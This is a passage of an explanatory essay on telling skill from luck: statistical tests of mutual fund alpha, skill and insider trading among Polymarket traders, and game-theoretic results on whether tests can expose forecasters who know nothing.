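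Fama and French drew the same months for all funds, which preserves the correlations between their returns. But they included funds with as few as eight months of returns. A fund that existed for 23 months may have only 11 in a simulated history, because many of the months drawn fall outside its lifetime. An alpha and four exposures estimated from 11 months can produce enormous t-statistics by chance. Other funds get extra months, but this does not offset the problem because extra data hardly changes their t-statistics. The lucky funds in the simulations therefore look so good that real skilled funds cannot beat them. When Harvey and Liu gave 5% of their simulated funds a large alpha, the Fama and French method detected any skill at most 15% of the time, even at the lenient 10% significance level.

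Harvey and Liu recommend drawing the same months for every fund but including only funds with at least 60 months of data. Researchers can instead keep funds with as few as 12 months and discard implausible t-statistics from the simulations, which removes about 15 of 2,876 funds each time. With these corrections, the evidence for skill in the real data falls between what the two earlier studies found.

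Even the corrected test is weak, so when such a test finds no skill, that is poor evidence that none exists. With the 60-month minimum, it detected the skilled funds in the five-year simulations only about 22% of the time. The highest alpha among the unskilled funds was on average higher than the highest among the skilled funds, because there were 19 times as many unskilled funds.

### Counting the skilled funds

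While the bootstrap tests whether any fund managers are skilled, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) estimated how many are in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*. They started with each fund's p-value, the probability that a fund with zero alpha would have a t-statistic at least as far from zero as that fund's. Among funds with zero alpha, every p-value is equally likely, so 40% of them have p-values above 0.6. Nearly all funds with a large positive or negative alpha have p-values close to zero, so almost every fund with a p-value above 0.6 should have zero alpha.

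In the paper's illustration, 30% of all funds have p-values above 0.6. If these are 40% of the zero-alpha funds, then zero-alpha funds make up 0.30/0.40, or 75%, of the total. At the 10% significance level, 5% of the zero-alpha funds will look significantly good by luck, which is 3.75% of all funds. If 5.6% of all funds look significantly good, then about 1.85% of all funds are skilled. The false discovery rate is 3.75/5.6, again about two-thirds.

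The team applied this to 2,076 American stock funds that existed between 1975 and 2006. They estimated that 75.4% had zero alpha, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha, though the last figure was too small to distinguish from zero. The share with positive alpha had been 14.4% in early 1990. When they treated each five-year stretch of a fund's life as a separate fund, 2.4% had positive alpha, so a few managers may have been skilled for a while.

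These figures measure alpha after all costs. A manager with zero alpha picks shares well enough to cover trading costs and fees, while someone buying shares at random would do worse. Before expenses, 9.6% of funds had positive alpha. Whether a manager counts as skilled therefore depends on whether alpha is measured before or after fees, which the management company usually sets.

Success can also end a manager's advantage. Jonathan Berk and Richard Green proposed that investors keep adding money to successful funds until the managers have more than they can invest well. The results fit this idea. Of the funds that attracted the most new money, 18% were skilled over the previous five years, but only 2.4% were over the following five. Even if a fund's past alpha was real, it may be a poor guide to what new investors will earn.

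Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, object that the method treats a lack of evidence for skill as a lack of skill. It depends on skilled funds having p-values near zero, which requires large alphas or long records. A fund with an expected t-statistic of 1, like the manager with a 2% alpha after twelve and a half years, has a p-value above 0.6 about 25% of the time, compared with 40% for a zero-alpha fund. A hundred such funds, all with positive alpha, would add about 63 to the estimated number of zero-alpha funds.

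In simulations based on real fund data, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou found that the method misclassified 65% of funds with alphas of plus or minus 2% as having zero alpha. Barras and his co-authors had found their method very accurate in their own simulations, but they had assumed alphas of around 3.5% and, according to the critics, 384 months of returns for every fund. The average real fund has about 150 months. Adding more funds does not correct the bias.

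They also point out that the published results are inconsistent. Fund expenses average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% should have positive alpha before expenses. The method finds only about 10%.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020) replied in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*. They reproduced these results, then changed some of the assumptions and extended the data to 2018. With these changes, the method misclassified 32% of funds with a 2% alpha, down from 65%. They agreed that users of the method should check how it performs on their data, especially when the sample is small.

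This supports the method more than the original estimate, which used data only up to 2006. The 75% is best read as an upper estimate of the share of funds with zero alpha. Some of the funds wrongly counted in it must be skilled, but many probably have negative alpha, since Fama and French found that the average investor in these funds underperforms by roughly what the funds cost to run.

Later studies using the false discovery rate have found much more skill elsewhere. Chen, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Do active Chinese equity fund managers produce positive alpha?*, estimated that 19.25% of funds in China were skilled, and ran simulations to check that the method suits Chinese data. Huang, Lee and Rennie (2025), in *Bond mutual fund performance*, estimated that 28.7% of 571 American bond fund managers were skilled. However, they measured skill by the money a manager adds before fees,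 and most of the benefit went to the companies that run the funds.

All these estimates assume that the researchers can see every fund, including the failures. An investment company that tests hundreds of trading rules and publishes only the best one hides its failures, as the swindler hides his other letters. LeCompte's *False Discovery Iceberg in Finance Research?* reports an argument by Marcos López de Prado and Frank Fabozzi that researchers cannot determine the false discovery rate from published statistics alone when such a search is hidden.

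### Whether winning funds keep winning

Checking whether the winners win again avoids most of these statistical methods. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes stock market indexes, does this every year. Its *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* for the end of 2025, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, follows 173 funds that invest in large companies and were in the top quarter of their category in 2023. Of these, 29% stayed in the top quarter in both 2024 and 2025. If results were random, the figure would be a quarter of a quarter, or 6.25%. In the previous year's report, the share that stayed in the top quarter was 0%.

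The 29% is not strong evidence of skill by itself, because the calculation that makes it look strong assumes each fund's luck is independent. Chance would have kept about 11 of the 173 funds at the top, but 50 stayed, which would almost never happen through independent luck. The same assumption also makes an earlier result look nearly impossible. Of the 164 large-company funds in the top quarter in 2021, none was still there after two more years, and independent luck would produce that about once in 40,000 tries.

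More likely, the funds' results are linked. Funds in the same category often hold similar shares, and the scorecard ranks them by performance without estimating alphas. For example, if funds full of technology shares do best one year, they will stay at the top together while those shares keep rising and drop out together when they fall. The 173 funds may therefore amount to only a few independent bets.

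The report's comparison of two three-year periods supports this explanation. Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter from the end of 2019 to the end of 2022, 49% were in the top quarter over the next three years. Only 6% of those in the top quarter in the first period stayed there. If luck alone had determined the results, independently in each period, similar percentages of both groups would have reached the top quarter. The reversal suggests that the same kinds of shares did badly in the first period and well in the second.

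None of the 164 actively managed large-company funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years. This is weak evidence against skill, because chance alone would have kept only 0.4% of them there, which is less than one fund. The test for the top half is more informative. Of the 334 large-company funds in the top half in 2021, 4.5% (15 funds) stayed there every year through 2025, compared with the 6.25% (about 21 funds) expected by chance. Ganti and colleagues take this as evidence that outperformance tends to be luck. But the shortfall is small, and among funds that invest in small companies the figure was 9.8%, above chance.

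Staying at the top every year is also a harsh test. A manager skilled enough to finish in the top half 60% of the time would do so four years in a row only 13% of the time.

Comparing whole five-year periods avoids that problem. Of the large-company funds in the top half from the end of 2015 to the end of 2020, 40% stayed there over the next five years and 35% fell to the bottom half. The rest closed, merged or changed style. Among small-company funds, only 15% of those in the top half stayed there, while 58% fell to the bottom half. Across all American share funds, 23% of those in the bottom quarter closed or merged within the next five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter.

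## What prediction market prices and profits reveal

Prediction markets, like share markets, test judgment with money, but every bet ends in a definite outcome. A contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain by buying at any price below 70 cents. Profit is a demanding test because it compares the forecaster with the market price, so MacKay's head of department could not have expected to make money by betting at the odds he copied.

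### How bets become a price

Suppose Farah and Gus each have $100 to bet on the same event. Farah gives it a 70% chance and Gus gives it 50%. Both follow the Kelly rule, which makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run if her probabilities are right. The rule is to split the money between Yes and No in proportion to those probabilities, so Farah puts $70 on Yes and $30 on No, while Gus puts $50 on each.

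Together they have put $120 on Yes and $80 on No. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, and the pair costs $1 because exactly one of them will pay out. The numbers match only if Yes costs 60 cents, since $120 then buys 200 Yes contracts and $80 buys 200 No contracts at 40 cents each. The price is therefore the average of the two beliefs. If one trader were richer, it would be an average weighted by wealth. (A Yes and a No contract together are worth exactly a dollar, so in practice Farah would buy $25 worth of Yes and keep $75 in cash.)

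If the event happens, Farah ends up with $116.67 and Gus with $83.33, so their shares of the money go from 50% each to 58% and 42%. If it doesn't happen, Farah has $75 and Gus has $125. In general,

new share = old share × (probability the trader gave to what happened) / (price of what happened).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It also means that the logarithm of a Kelly bettor's wealth grows by her log score minus the market's, so the total growth in that logarithm measures how much better than the price she has forecast.

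Farah now has more influence over the next price. If she and Gus each give a second event the same probability they gave the first, the price will be 61.7 cents. The formula uses her 70% regardless of whether it came from analysis, a tip or a guess. If the true chance is 70% every time, she will typically have about ten times as much money as Gus after 28 such events. If she was relying on tips and then has to guess, her guesses will count for about ten times as much as his opinions until she loses the money.

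Real traders don't follow the Kelly rule exactly, and a newcomer can bring in a fortune made elsewhere, but active traders still seem to matter most. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied trading on Kalshi, an American exchange, in the month before the 2024 presidential election. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Those who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But people who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to the politics of the area where they lived.

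Kalshi and three other markets without tight betting limits had better Brier scores for the national race (0.166 to 0.185) than three forecasts based on polls (0.241 to 0.252). This is limited evidence of skill because it comes from a single election. The scores correspond to a chance of about 58% for Donald Trump in the markets and about 50% in the forecasts. If Harris had won, the same prices would have scored about 0.34 and the forecasts about 0.25. In 24 contracts on individual House districts, where people traded less than $250,000 in total, FiveThirtyEight's model did better than Kalshi's prices (0.192 against 0.241).

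Frequent trading does not guarantee success either. Kalshi's most active traders had the highest returns, but Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) found that, over six weeks, 33% of Polymarket accounts that made at least 1,000 trades lost more than $1,000, while 27% gained that much.

### Separating skilled traders from lucky ones

Polymarket, the largest prediction market by trading volume, records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can follow every account. *Prediction Market Accuracy* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classified 1.72 million accounts that traded between 2023 and 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes that study's method, a sign-randomization test with five steps for each account.

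1. Keep the event, contract, size, price and time of every trade as they were.
2. Toss a coin for each event. On heads, leave the account's trades in that event alone. On tails, turn every purchase into a sale and every sale into a purchase. All the trades in one event flip together, because buying "Trump wins" and selling "Harris wins" amount to the same bet.
3. Add up what the account would have earned.
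4. Repeat the last two steps 10,000 times.
5. Compare the account's real profit with the simulated ones. If it is in the top 5%, the account is a skilled winner, and if it is in the bottom 5%, the account is an unskilled loser.

| Class | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners (made money, but not significantly) | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers (lost money, but not significantly) | 61.4% |
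| Unskilled losers | 6.4% |
| Market makers (offer to both buy and sell) | 0.1% |

A 5% cutoff can let through up to 5% of accounts by luck, so the 3.14% does not by itself show that anyone is skilled. But many accounts traded in too few events to pass, however skilled their owners were. Four coin tosses have only 16 possible outcomes, so even a perfect record across four events gives a p-value of 1/16, or about 6%.

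Among the biggest winners by profit, only 12% did significantly better than their simulations, according to The Jerusalem Post. The share is small because profit depends heavily on bet size. A trader who puts $1 million on one toss-up and wins makes $1 million, but half of his simulations do just as well. Someone who wins 300 out of 500 even-money bets of $100 makes only $10,000, yet a guesser would match her less than once in 100,000 attempts. Lucky winners took about 69% of all gains on Polymarket.

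A second test on different events gives stronger evidence of skill. Of the accounts that passed on one set of events, 44% also passed on a randomly chosen set that the researchers had held back. The figure for mutual funds is about 10%, and luck alone should produce about 5%. The Jerusalem Post reports that about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on the second set.

The 44% probably overstates how many would stay skilled the following year. Both sets contain events from the same period, as did the random halves in the Good Judgment Project, so the same luck or temporary advantage can affect both.

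The test, as Nechepurenko describes it, is also unreliable for bets that nearly always win. Suppose an account buys equal amounts of fifteen contracts at 95 cents, each with a 95% chance of paying out. It has no advantage over the market, but it has a 46% chance of winning all fifteen bets. Reversing a winning bet turns a gain of 5 cents into a loss of 5 cents, so an unbroken run of wins has a p-value of about 1 in 33,000. The simulations leave out the 95-cent loss that makes the price fair, because it has not happened yet. The account would then have a 46% chance of passing the test again on another fifteen events. Oz's hedge fund posed the same problem, and it means that some of the 44% may simply have bought favourites and not yet had a large loss.

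Even when a trader is classified as skilled for good reasons, the classification doesn't show what kind of question they are good at. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency make up about 89% of Polymarket's volume, and the classification pools all skilled winners. Nechepurenko points out that such a winner could be a basketball bettor who reads injury news quickly, a weather modeller, or an official with access to secrets.

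Traders can also lose money when they have the facts right. In April 2026 the price of a contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by the end of the month fell almost to zero, because traders thought that an American rescue operation there did not count as entering. The contract resolved as Yes, so those who had bet on No were wrong about how the rules would apply. The test would class them as unskilled if they often made this kind of mistake.

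### Whether profits last

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets*, are more doubtful about skill. They studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that performance persists modestly from month to month, but they say this may reflect how accounts enter the sample rather than skill.

Suppose 100 gamblers stake all their money on a toss-up each month, while 100 cautious traders bet a dollar at a time. Gamblers who lose have no money left and stop trading. A study of only the accounts still active after two months will include about 25 gamblers, all of whom won twice. They will lead the rankings in both months without any skill.

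The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a few skilled traders hardly affect an average over everyone. Suppose 3% of accounts have an 80% chance of a profitable month and the rest have a 40% chance. Of the accounts that made money one month, about 42% would make money the next, compared with 40% of those that lost money. Persistence would look negligible across the whole market, even though some traders were very good. Gómez-Cram and colleagues tested whether accounts that stood out on some events also stood out on others, while Akey and colleagues followed monthly results over time. The second comparison is closer to the problem of choosing a trader today.

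The studies differ more on what successful traders are good at. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram attributes most of the movement of prices toward the truth to an informed minority of about 3%. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to use limit orders, which name a price and wait for someone to accept it, while unsuccessful ones use market orders, which accept whatever price is on offer. A trader can profit from limit orders without knowing anything about the event. For example, a trader who always pays 48 cents for contracts with an even chance of paying $1 makes an average of 2 cents on each. After about 1,700 events, she would have an even chance of passing the coin-toss test, and an automated account could trade that many. So some of the winners identified as skilled may be good at trading but only ordinary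 forecasters.

### Linked bets and copied trades

Anyone can look up a Polymarket account's history, so some people copy the trades of accounts that have done well. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) examined whether this makes sense, using data up to October 2026 on 1,101 accounts chosen for their recent profits and activity.

They first looked at how easily luck can pass for skill when bets are linked. For example, a trader might buy ten contracts at 50 cents that all depend on the same football match. If a researcher treats them as independent, winning all ten looks like a 1-in-1,024 event, when the chance was really one in two. In simulations with known skill, a test that allowed for such links had a false discovery rate of 0.4% to 0.6%. When the researchers ignored the links, the rate rose to between 12.5% and 39.4%. The simulated markets may not match Polymarket closely, but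 they suggest that a leaderboard that counts every contract separately will contain many accounts that were lucky once. (The coin-toss test avoids this within an event, because all the trades flip together, but not when two events depend on the same news.)

The way researchers group contracts can reverse a finding about the whole market. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated the return on Polymarket contracts bought for less than 10 cents. These contracts lost 6.3 cents per dollar when each counted equally, but gained 4.1 cents per dollar when the researchers combined each event's contracts and then averaged over events.

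Win rates are also a poor guide to skill, because they depend on the prices an account pays. An account that buys only at 90 cents should win nine times out of ten without any special knowledge. Of the accounts whose price preferences Jia and Sun could assess, 40% preferred expensive contracts. A fairer test compares the number of wins with the number that the prices implied.

When Jia and Sun tried to predict whether an account would make money in a given week, their best model improved on a constant forecast by less than 1% (Brier scores of 0.2459 and 0.2480) once they left out cases in which the account had made exactly zero the week before. With those cases included, past profit looked more useful. An account that made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next, and a model based on past profit and activity had a Brier score of 0.2278, against 0.2493 for a constant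 forecast. Many of the accounts with zero profit had probably not been trading. If so, that model was mostly predicting who would be active, which is of little use to someone choosing whom to copy.

Jia and Sun then built a system that copied trades within five minutes, at about $1 each. In a simulation using real market offers, it made 283 purchases and gained $44.18. But one bet on the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum gained $56.07, and without it the system would have lost $11.89. With real money, it made 20 purchases and lost $3.04. Twenty bets of a dollar can easily gain or lose that much by chance, so the live trial doesn't show whether copying is profitable.

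In 13 of the 20 live purchases, the system paid more than the trader it was copying, and the median difference was one cent per contract. The first buyer takes the cheapest offers, leaving the follower with more expensive ones. If the original trader's advantage is 2 cents, paying an extra cent removes half of it. Copying works even worse if the original trader profits from limit orders, because a follower who wants the same contract immediately has to accept someone else's price.

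A follower also can't be sure how many other accounts the same person owns. The letter-writing swindler could run his scheme with 1,024 accounts of a dollar each, and one of them would win ten bets in a row, turning $1 into $1,024. His gains and losses across the accounts would cancel out, so he would pay only trading costs to produce the record.

### Trading on inside information

A soldier who bets on a raid after seeing the orders for it is like the official who forecasts her own ministry's decisions. He succeeds because he has inside information, not because he is lucky or has good judgment.

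The Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC) looked for signs of this in longshot bets, which it defined as bets of at least $2,500 at a price of 35 cents or less. At fair prices, no more than 35% of them should win. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) gives a success rate of 14% across Polymarket, 25% in politics, and 52% in contracts on military and defence matters. On the day the US attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, traders placed 19 such bets in the hours before the strike, and eight accounts made $1.8 million. The operation relied on stealth aircraft and decoys, so the public had no obvious way to guess the timing.

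This is good evidence that some people knew, but it is weaker than 52% against 35% would be over many independent bets. All 19 of those bets depended on one attack, and a few surprise operations could raise the rate for the whole category. Winning longshots were also most common shortly before contracts closed, so some of those buyers may have read the first news reports and acted before the price adjusted.

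In April 2026, US prosecutors brought the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. They charged Gannon Van Dyke, an Army Special Forces master sergeant, with using classified information about the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They allege that he placed thirteen bets between December 27 and January 2 and made about $409,881. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) also cites a case brought over the Maduro contract by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives.

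Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began in New York on December 7 (Inquisitr, *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000*, 2026). In opening statements, a prosecutor told the jury that Van Dyke had broken his oath to protect classified information, while his lawyer denied that he had used any (ABC News, *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture*, 2026). The trial also has to settle whether the contracts are swaps, a type of derivative (Tupikova, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, 2026).

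Gómez-Cram and colleagues examined three accounts that bet heavily on Maduro's removal just before the raid. One had made $409,882, almost exactly the profit in the indictment. If the prosecutors are right, very little of that profit came from luck. But the coin-toss test classified all three accounts as lucky winners, because half of its simulations do as well as an account with a single winning bet.

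To find such accounts, the researchers used a separate rule, which flags accounts that opened within a week before an event, traded only in that event, stopped when it resolved, and made at least $1,000. It flagged 1,950 accounts, with a median profit of $2,758. Nechepurenko notes that the rule will also catch newcomers who placed one bet on a famous event and left. The researchers report that the flagged accounts' trades strongly predicted outcomes, but this is partly because the rule excludes newcomers who guessed wrong and lost money.

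Akey and colleagues examined how the most successful Polymarket accounts traded and concluded that insiders are unlikely to account for the largest fortunes. The accounts flagged as suspicious made about $29 million in total, and Mitts and Ofir, using a broader screen, put suspicious profits at $143 million. A person with a secret can usually profit from it only once, whereas someone who gets slightly better prices can profit thousands of times.

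### Accurate prices without good reasons

One reply is that a prediction market can be useful as long as its prices are accurate, whatever the traders' reasons. A shipping company deciding whether to avoid Venezuelan ports wants the best available probability of an attack. If a soldier's bets move the price closer to the truth, the company gets a better forecast and does not need to know why the price moved.

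This is right about how to judge a price, which anyone can score against outcomes like any other forecast. But it depends on insiders' knowledge reaching the price, and often little of it seems to. According to prosecutors, Van Dyke turned $33,934 into more than $440,000, so he must have paid less than 8 cents on average for contracts that pay $1. If he knew what they allege, the shipping company would have seen a low probability even while he was buying. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that trading by the accounts they flagged did not significantly reduce pricing errors, although many of those accounts may not have belonged to insiders.

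Nechepurenko proposes measuring how much of a contract's eventual price movement comes before the news. If a contract opens at 10 cents, trades at 55 cents just before the first report, and eventually pays $1, then 45 cents of the 90-cent rise, or half, came before the news. Only one of 18 contracts on the conflict between the United States and Iran had enough data for the calculation, and 11% of its price movement came before the news.

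Accurate prices can also do harm when they reveal information that is secret for a reason. A shipping company could learn of a planned raid from the price, but so could the people the raid is meant to surprise. ACDC's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) warns that if speculators can spot insiders' bets and act on them in real time, foreign militaries can too.

The reply also leaves open how far to trust the same market on other questions. Prices on military raids may be accurate because soldiers bet on the raids, but nobody has inside information about next year's earthquakes. Even on raids, prices may become less reliable if prosecutions deter insiders from trading, and the market's record from earlier years would not show the change.

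## When someone who knows nothing can pass the test

Oz, the imaginary hedge fund manager, chose his bets to produce the returns investors were looking for. A strategic forecaster similarly chooses probabilities to pass a known test, whether or not he knows anything about the events. Since the 1990s, economists and statisticians have studied which tests can catch him, and they have proved that a large class of tests cannot.

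Researchers usually describe the problem as a game. A tester, Ines, announces a rule for passing or failing a forecaster, Hugo. Each day Hugo states a probability of rain, and then it either rains or stays dry. After some days, Ines applies her rule to his forecasts and the weather. Hugo knows the rule but nothing about the weather. Ines wants to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities, and she makes no assumptions about how the weather works.

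### Calibration without knowledge

Suppose Ines checks only that Hugo's average forecast matches the share of wet days. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that he can pass by saying 0% on the first day, then 100% after each wet day and 0% after each dry one. If six days turn out wet, dry, dry, wet, wet and dry, he says 0%, 100%, 0%, 0%, 100% and 100%. His forecasts average 50%, and it rained on half the days. However long he continues, the number of times he has said 100% will be within one of the number of wet days. Yet his Brier score over the six days is 0.67, far worse than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50%.

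Calibration is harder to fake because Ines checks each stated probability separately. Hugo can't guarantee it without randomness, because it might rain exactly when his forecast is below 50%, which would make all his low forecasts too low and all his high ones too high. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that he can succeed whatever the weather if he picks his forecasts partly at random. This holds even if the weather depends on his method, as long as it doesn't depend on that day's random draw. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that many journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and that it took seven years to publish.

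*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple method. Hugo uses only round forecasts, such as 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. For each one he tracks a gap, which is the number of wet days he has had with that forecast minus the number it implied. If he has said 60% on 20 days and 14 were wet, the gap is 14 − 12 = +2, so 60% has been too low. When a forecast has a gap of zero, he uses it. Otherwise he finds two neighbouring forecasts, the lower with a positive gap and the higher with a negative one, and picks one of them at random, giving the one whose gap is closer to zero the higher probability. Such a pair always exists, because the gap for 0% is never negative and the gap for 100% is never positive.

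Suppose the gaps are +2 at 60% and −1 at 70%, and no forecast has a gap of zero. Hugo says 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3. The next five days might go like this.

| Day | Chance of saying 60% | Forecast drawn | Weather | Gap at 60% | Gap at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 33% | 70% | Wet | +2.0 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 26% | 60% | Dry | +1.4 | −0.7 |
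| 3 | 33% | 70% | Dry | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | Wet | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| 5 | 44% | 70% | Wet | +1.8 | −1.1 |

Rain either widens the gap at 60% or narrows the one at 70%, and a dry day either narrows the first or widens the second. The draw balances these effects, so no pattern of weather can keep widening both gaps. The gaps may still grow, but slowly compared with the number of days. Foster and Hart prove that a slight variant of the recipe brings the average error down to half a step, or five percentage points here. They call the method "backcasting" because it only corrects past errors. Hart shows that 1,000 days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most ten points, and 8,000 are enough for five.

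Calibration is also a weak check on forecasters who know something. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives the example of a place where each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. An expert could forecast an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. She could also blur her forecasts by saying 60% on a mixture of days, two thirds of them after rain, and 40% on the rest. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but the blurred set has a worse expected Brier score, 0.24 instead of 0.16. Jain and Perchet show that a financial website may prefer blurred forecasts, because precise ones reduce the time users spend on the site.

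### Why other tests fail too

Suppose Ines gives up on calibration and tests Hugo on ten days of weather at once, which could follow any of 1,024 sequences of wet and dry days. He must name the 51 sequences he thinks least likely, and he fails if one of them happens. Someone who knows the true probabilities fails at most 5% of the time, because the 51 least likely sequences have a combined probability of at most 51/1,024. But if Hugo knows nothing and picks 51 sequences at random, he also fails only about 5% of the time, whichever sequence occurs.

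Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved this for every test that ends after a fixed number of days. If the test passes anyone who knows the true process with probability at least 1 − ε, a forecaster who knows nothing about it has a randomized strategy that passes with almost the same probability on every sequence of outcomes.

1. Imagine that an opponent, the rainmaker, controls the weather and wants Hugo to fail.
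2. Suppose the rainmaker has to choose a method first, possibly a random one, and Hugo finds out what it is. He can then calculate the true probability of rain each day and announce it.
3. Ines has promised to pass anyone who knows the true probabilities, so Hugo passes with probability at least 1 − ε. He therefore has a good reply to every method the rainmaker might choose.
4. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, it makes no difference in such a game who commits first, as long as both players can randomize. So Hugo has a single strategy that works against all the rainmaker's methods.
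5. Those methods include every fixed sequence of wet and dry days, so the strategy works whatever the weather does.

Step 4 holds because both players can randomize and the game is finite. Without those conditions, Hugo could have a way to pass against each of the rainmaker's strategies but no single way to pass against them all. (When forecasts can take any value, Hugo's chance of passing may be slightly lower, by as little as he likes.) The argument also assumes that Hugo knows the rule, that the rainmaker can't see his random draw in time to respond, and that Ines must pass anyone who knows the truth, whatever it is.

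Shmaya proved in 2008 that, even with endless data, an ignorant forecaster can pass any ordinary test that uses only the daily forecasts and the outcomes. But as Sandroni and Shmaya note in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (2013), such proofs show that a strategy exists without explaining how to construct it, so for some tests the forecaster may have no practical way to cheat.

### Asking for more or assuming more

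Ines could demand a complete theory before the first day, giving the probability of rain after every possible history, including those that never happen. Such a theory needs 1,023 probabilities for ten days and over a billion for thirty. *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) showed that a test of such theories can defeat every randomizing forecaster on some sequences, though the proof needs an extra assumption about infinite sets. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) removed that assumption and constructed a test explicitly.

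Their test starts from an infinite list of weather sequences that comes arbitrarily close to every possible sequence. Around each listed sequence, Ines marks a region containing all the sequences that share its first days. She requires enough shared days that, under Hugo's theory, the weather has at most a 1/2 chance of falling in at least one region. She repeats this with smaller regions for 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and rejects the theory if the weather falls in a marked region every time. A true theory has no chance of being rejected. But Ines uses the same list for every theory, so the marked regions of different theories overlap. No matter how Hugo randomizes among theories, some weather sequence falls in the marked regions of practically every theory he might draw, and he would be certain to fail if it occurred.

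But that weather may be very unlikely. For any finite set of processes, such as ten rival climate models, Hugo can randomize so that he almost certainly passes under each of them. Ines also can't set a closing date, because the minimax argument applies to complete theories too once she has to decide after a fixed number of days. The test with 51 sequences illustrates this.

Ines could instead assume something about the weather. Suppose she knows that the chance of rain is the same every day, either 30% or 70%, and makes Hugo say which. After 100 days, anyone who knew the answer will almost certainly be proved right, while Hugo can't guarantee better than an even chance of passing. But suppose she must also pass someone who knows only that a coin toss decided between 30% and 70%. That person knows the true process, because the toss is part of it. Hugo can give the same forecasts, so he will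 usually pass too. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, trace the whole paradox to treating a random choice between processes as just another process.

Sandroni and Shmaya studied the assumption that the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect a sequence's probability. Hugo can still pass when the data are finite, but they found a test using endless data that he can't be sure of passing. But if the weather doesn't behave as Ines assumes, she may fail forecasters who know how it really behaves.

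### Testing forecasters against each other

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose testing forecasters together by checking, for example, the days when one gives a 40% chance of rain and another gives 30%. The frequency of rain on those days can't match both forecasts. Someone who knows the true probabilities passes this cross-calibration test whatever the others do. When such a person takes part, a forecaster who knows nothing fails under nearly all possible processes, though "nearly all" is meant in a topological sense that doesn't give a probability of failing.

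Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what happened and chooses the forecaster with the larger product, which amounts to comparing total log scores. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% every day and it rains on 70 days out of 100. Someone who always says 70% ends up with a product about 3,700 times that of someone who always says 50%. However Hugo picks his forecasts, even at random, the chance that his product ever reaches 20 times a true expert's is at most 1 in 20. The test identifies the expert within a fixed time unless Hugo's forecasts are close to the truth on all but a limited number of days.

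This assumes that one of the two is an expert. If both are ignorant, the test still chooses one of them. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) cites another result by Olszewski and Sandroni, that two ignorant forecasters acting independently can pass a comparative test even with endless data. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version that two ignorant forecasters can rarely both pass, again in the topological sense, but it also fails some true experts. This version works only if the forecasters can't coordinate their random draws. If they can, they may give identical forecasts every day and leave Ines no disagreements to check. Two forecasters who copy the same bookmaker would cause the same problem.

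### Contracts that put off impostors

Ines could also offer terms that only an expert would accept. Barreras and Riascos suggest paying each of two forecasters according to how far he beats the other's Brier score, plus a small bonus. A true expert accepts because he expects to gain, while an ignorant forecaster who judges the offer by its worst case declines because his rival may be a true expert. But two ignorant forecasters who agree to give identical forecasts can each collect the bonus.

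With only one expert, no contract can screen out charlatans if expertise means already knowing the probabilities, because any contract acceptable to every expert is also acceptable to a charlatan, whatever he believes. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) gets a more hopeful result by treating expertise as the ability to find things out. In its contract, the expert receives a fee, names the outcome he thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens.

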